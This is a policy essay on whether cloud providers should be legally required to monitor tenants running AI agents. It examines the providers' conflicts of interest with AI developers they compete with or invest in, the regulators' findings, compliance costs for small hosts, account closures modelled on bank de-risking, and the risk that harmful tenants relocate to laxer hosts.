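The law can limit what a cloud provider tells the government about its tenants, but some tenants have more reason to keep secrets from the provider than from the government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the three largest clouds, all build AI models and own stakes in other companies that do. If they had to monitor their tenants, they would be monitoring many of their rivals. The same duty would cost a small host far more per tenant than a large one. Some harmful tenants would also move to wherever the checks were weakest.

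### Who owns what

Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Three providers took 61 per cent of that spending.

| Provider | Share of spending | Some of its own models | Stakes in other model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 26% | Nova | 14.7% of Anthropic, about 5% of OpenAI |
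| Microsoft | 19% | MAI, Phi | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; a smaller investment in Anthropic |
| Google | 16% | Gemini | 13.7% of Anthropic |

The Anthropic percentages are projections from the company's filing for its November share sale, and the shares generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's stake in OpenAI comes from a $50 billion investment that OpenAI announced in February in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The 5 per cent figure is an estimate from Mwachia (2026), *Amazon Deepens AI Bet With $50 Billion OpenAI Investment*. The commentator M.G. Siegler, in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), calls such stakes hedges on the cloud companies' own AI work, meaning that Amazon still gains if its models lose to Anthropic's.

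Money also flows back from the developers to the clouds. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion from July to September, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $100 billion on AWS over ten years, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Some model developers have become cloud providers. Synergy now counts Anthropic as one, with 2 per cent of the market, and SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, as another, with 3 per cent. A duty on cloud providers might therefore require Anthropic to watch agents that run on its competitors' models.

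### Too strict with rivals, too lenient with partners

Suppose a start-up sells a coding agent that competes with Google's, runs it on machines rented from Google Cloud and sends its requests to OpenAI. Google could see from metadata alone how fast the start-up was growing, that it had chosen OpenAI's model over Gemini, and when it began to test a replacement. Google can already collect much of this data. A legal duty to look for harmful agents would give Google a reason to collect more, keep it longer and have employees study it.

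Suppose an alarm goes off the week the start-up launches a product, and Google suspends the start-up's machines for three days. Google may be acting in good faith, since coding agents routinely delete files and open connections, which can trigger an alarm. But the start-up can't tell whether Google would have phoned a Gemini customer first. Providers' contracts already allow such suspensions, but a legal duty to act would make them harder to challenge, because the provider could say the law required it.

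The ties could also make a provider too lenient, which is probably the greater danger to outsiders. If Microsoft's staff noticed an agent in OpenAI's systems attacking another company, suspending OpenAI's account would interrupt one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue and might lower the value of its stake in OpenAI. Amazon would face a similar choice with Anthropic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a model developer, and developers of that size are the customers a cloud provider has the most to lose by upsetting.

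### What competition authorities have found

The FTC, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, has studied these partnerships more closely than any other authority. For *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), FTC staff read internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They reported that all three cloud companies sell access to other developers' models alongside their own, so they can see which models customers use and how much, and that at least one used such figures to make business decisions. This affects developers outside the partnerships too, since Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models at the time. In an internal document, one company described the risk of cloud partners "cloning" their partners' research.

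The staff also thought that a cloud provider might consider limiting computing power for its partner's competitors. They didn't find that any provider had done so, or that anyone had acted illegally. Their evidence covered three partnerships and ended in September 2024. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (Ferguson, 2025). The partnerships have grown a lot since. The FTC put total investment in the three at more than $20 billion, and Amazon later invested $50 billion in OpenAI alone.

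Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found harm to competition in software licensing. Its *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, recommended considering special rules for AWS and Microsoft. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), each receives up to 40 per cent of British customers' cloud spending and has significant market power. The investigation found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud. This is the best evidence that a cloud provider will use its control of one product to weaken rivals in another, but it concerns high prices, which are very different from invented security threats.

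The CMA also found that fees for moving data and technical differences between clouds make it hard for customers to leave. In March 2026 it accepted voluntary steps from both companies, such as dropping those fees for customers who switch, and put off a formal cloud investigation. Tech Policy Press noted that these commitments are not binding. By October the CMA thought the companies could do more, and in November it began asking developers how they use the systems that control log-ins and permissions on each cloud, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). That inquiry is relevant to proposals for cloud providers to issue identifiers to agents, because an identifier that worked only on the cloud that issued it would give the agent's operator another reason to stay.

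The EU has gone furthest, naming AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" on 8 December 2026 under its Digital Markets Act, which sets extra rules for dominant technology companies. They have six months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The Act normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Kirkwood's (2026) *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* explains that cloud providers had not been covered because they mostly sell to companies, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission relied on a market investigation instead.

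The EU's Digital Markets Act already addresses part of the conflict of interest by barring gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. A gatekeeper that breaks the Act's rules can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Google Cloud isn't a gatekeeper, which Microsoft has criticised, and that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court. Kirkwood notes that few of the Act's rules were written with cloud services in mind.

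### What a duty costs a small host

Some of the cost of a duty is the same for every provider. To have one person reading complaints at all hours, a provider has to cover 168 hours a week, which takes about five full-time employees once they have had their holidays. If F is the fixed cost per year, N the number of tenants and c the extra cost of each tenant, then:

cost per tenant = F/N + c

Suppose the five employees cost $500,000 a year, software and audits add $100,000, and each tenant adds $1. A host with 1,000 tenants would pay $601 per tenant, while one with 1,000,000 would pay $1.60. The table adds a cheaper duty and a more expensive one, also with invented costs.

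| Duty | Fixed cost | Extra cost per tenant | Cost per tenant, 1,000 tenants | Cost per tenant, 1,000,000 tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep address records and answer complaints in office hours | $50,000 | $0.50 | $50.50 | $0.55 |
| Answer complaints at all hours | $600,000 | $1 | $601 | $1.60 |
| Monitor every tenant and review the alarms | $3,000,000 | $5 | $3,005 | $8 |

If the average tenant pays $2,000 a year, the cheapest duty would cost the small host about 2.5 per cent of its revenue, and the next cheapest about 30 per cent. Monitoring would cost more than the small host's total revenue, but 0.4 per cent of the large provider's.

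The small host would also get little for its money. If one tenant in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier examples, a host with 1,000 tenants would usually have no harmful tenants, and its night staff would rarely receive a complaint.

Large companies that ask for regulation are often criticized for trying to burden smaller competitors. Endicott (2026) wrote in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire* that Microsoft's push for AI rules looked like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". The criticism is fair for any duty with a high fixed cost, which is harder for a small company to absorb. It is less convincing for the customer checks in Microsoft's framework, because those would apply only to customers who want very large amounts of computing or access to high-risk capabilities. A host that rents small machines to online shops would have no customers to check. The burden would fall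 mainly on specialist AI clouds, some of which compete with Microsoft.

Duties can also grow with a provider's size. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its complaint rules to every host but exempts small companies from many of its further rules for online platforms. A law on agents could require all providers to keep address records and a working complaints address, and only larger ones to run a night desk. On the figures above, a provider with about 32,000 tenants or more would spend less than 1 per cent of its revenue on the desk.

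If all small hosts were exempt, fraudsters would know which hosts to use. Some small hosts are also much more dangerous than their size suggests, and one with 50 harmful tenants out of 1,000 should not be exempt. The exemption could therefore end when a host has had, say, five confirmed attacks in a year.

Letting small hosts share a night desk would lower their costs and protect victims better than exempting them would. If 50 hosts, each with 1,000 tenants, shared one desk, the cost per tenant would fall from $601 to $13. The desk would need authority to restrict machines at all 50 hosts, and the hosts would have to trust it with their connection records.

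### Why banks close accounts they could keep

Companies tend to drop customers who bring in little money but could lead to a large fine. Banks, for example, often close such a customer's account, or refuse a whole category of customers, without showing that the person did anything wrong. This is known as de-risking.

The US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that about 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border, where officials watch closely for money laundering, had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to that risk. In 2013 Barclays, a British bank, decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies. One of them, Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad, had to go to court to delay the closure. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop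 such customers.

The same calculation would often favour closing a small cloud account. Suppose a tenant brings in $40 of profit a year, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends half an hour on each alarm. Two false alarms a year would cost the provider $60, so it would do better to close the account. A provider might go further and ban agents from its cheapest accounts, because that is easier than learning to tell good agents from bad ones. The furniture importer would then lose its agent even though nobody had complained about it.

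Wrongly closing a customer's account does more harm in a concentrated market. If the three largest providers shared a list of suspended customers, one mistaken entry could cut a business off from all three, which hold 61 per cent of the market. A business that had built its systems around one cloud might take months to rebuild them on another. According to the FTC, OpenAI agreed in 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud and still seemed to be moving 17 months later.

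The law can change providers' incentives. It could fine them for ignoring complaints that their own records confirm, as with reporting, but not for keeping a customer who later turns out to be harmful. It could also require providers to give notice and a reason before permanently closing an account, except where there is evidence of fraud. Providers could still restrict a machine at once to stop an attack.

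### Where harmful tenants would go

A harmful tenant who leaves a large cloud has several alternatives. If the duty covered only the three largest providers, 39 per cent of the market would be outside it, including fast-growing specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to find it very hard to make a profit. An unprofitable host has little money for staff to handle abuse and a strong reason to accept any paying customer.

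Moving is much easier for a fraudster than for an honest business. His agent may have no data worth keeping, so he can restart it on another host within minutes. The dental clinics, with years of patient records and staff who know one system, would find moving slow and expensive. This weakens the argument that regulation would drive ordinary customers abroad, at least for the cheaper duties, since few companies would rebuild their systems to save $1.60 a year. But the tenants who do leave will tend to be the ones the duty was meant to catch.

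Offshore banking provides similar evidence. Around 2009, the large economies pressed tax havens to sign bilateral treaties to exchange information about bank accounts. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that people hiding money mostly moved it to havens that had no treaty with their own country rather than bringing it home, so the least cooperative havens gained deposits.

Broader rules worked better. About a hundred countries later agreed to share account information automatically under a common standard. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated that this cut the deposits foreigners held in offshore centres by 11.5 per cent. They also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which had not joined. A common rule for cloud providers would have the same weakness if a country with a large hosting industry stayed out.

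Harmful agents might not move as readily as bank deposits do. Deposits earn the same return almost anywhere, but a host that tolerates abuse charges fraudsters more, and blocklists may keep their emails from reaching victims. A reporting duty could therefore make harmful tenants' work slower and less profitable even if most of them moved to other hosts, though nobody has measured this for agents. Disconnecting the web host McColo had that effect on its harmful tenants for about four months.

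An operator can also avoid cloud providers, and any duty placed on them, by running a downloadable model on a home or office computer. The computer's traffic would still pass through an internet provider, which can match an address to a subscriber, and the agent's victims would still have their own logs. But nobody outside could copy the computer's disk or shut it down remotely, and the internet provider could at most cut the connection.

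The more capable downloadable models need expensive chips, so many operators will still prefer to rent. A modest duty would give them little reason to stop, but a duty to inspect every tenant's files would give both privacy-minded businesses and criminals a reason to buy their own machines. Investigators would then lose the provider's records of both groups.

Common minimum rules would limit this movement between hosts if they were cheap enough for most countries to adopt. Governments are more likely to agree to require address records, a reachable complaints desk and a deadline for urgent cases than to require searches, which European law restricts. Governments could also press hosts outside the agreement by requiring the networks that connect those hosts to pass on complaints and, after repeated confirmed attacks, to block the machines responsible.

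### Keeping safety work out of sales

A provider can reduce the conflict of interest by separating the employees who handle abuse from those who sell or develop AI. The abuse team would have its own managers, and its pay would not depend on sales. Only that team could open its records, and the system would log each time somebody opened a tenant's file.

In the 1990s, stock analysts at investment banks were supposed to give independent advice, but some praised companies whose business their banks wanted. In 2003, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate analysts from bankers, both physically and in how they were paid. Cloud providers would need similarly strict rules to separate safety staff from sales staff, because a separate safety office would be nearly pointless if a sales director could call its head about a valuable customer.

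Separating the safety team from the engineers who build a provider's AI products also has a drawback, because those engineers may be the best people to recognise what a strange agent is doing. The safety team could ask them about an anonymised sample of the traffic, though they might still recognise a distinctive customer.

Rules on data use would address the temptation more directly. A law could let providers use safety records only to investigate harm, protect the service and answer lawful requests, and forbid their use in pricing, product planning or investment decisions. There is a precedent in the European Commission's 2022 decision to accept Amazon's promise to stop using independent sellers' non-public data to help its own competing retail business. Access logs are essential to enforcing such a ban because an outsider would struggle to prove that a product manager had acted on a forbidden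 figure.

An independent body that received providers' reports could check whether a provider was too harsh on competitors or too lenient on companies in which it owns a stake. Suppose that, after confirming a complaint, a provider suspends 10 per cent of ordinary tenants but 6 out of 20 AI companies that compete with it. If it treated both groups alike, six or more suspensions among the 20 would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. That would justify reading the files, though it wouldn't prove unfairness, because the AI companies' cases may have been more serious. The body should also examine confirmed complaints about companies in which the provider owns a stake, especially complaints that led to no action.

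This comparison works only if the provider reports its decisions not to act as well as its actions. A body that saw only suspensions would never learn that the provider had left a partner's machine running. The body would also need employees who could judge technical evidence and who didn't expect to work for a cloud company next. Where a provider has a large stake in the tenant, the law could let the body decide, instead of the provider, whether the tenant's machine may stay online after an attack. In an emergency, the provider would block the attack first and send the body the evidence within hours.
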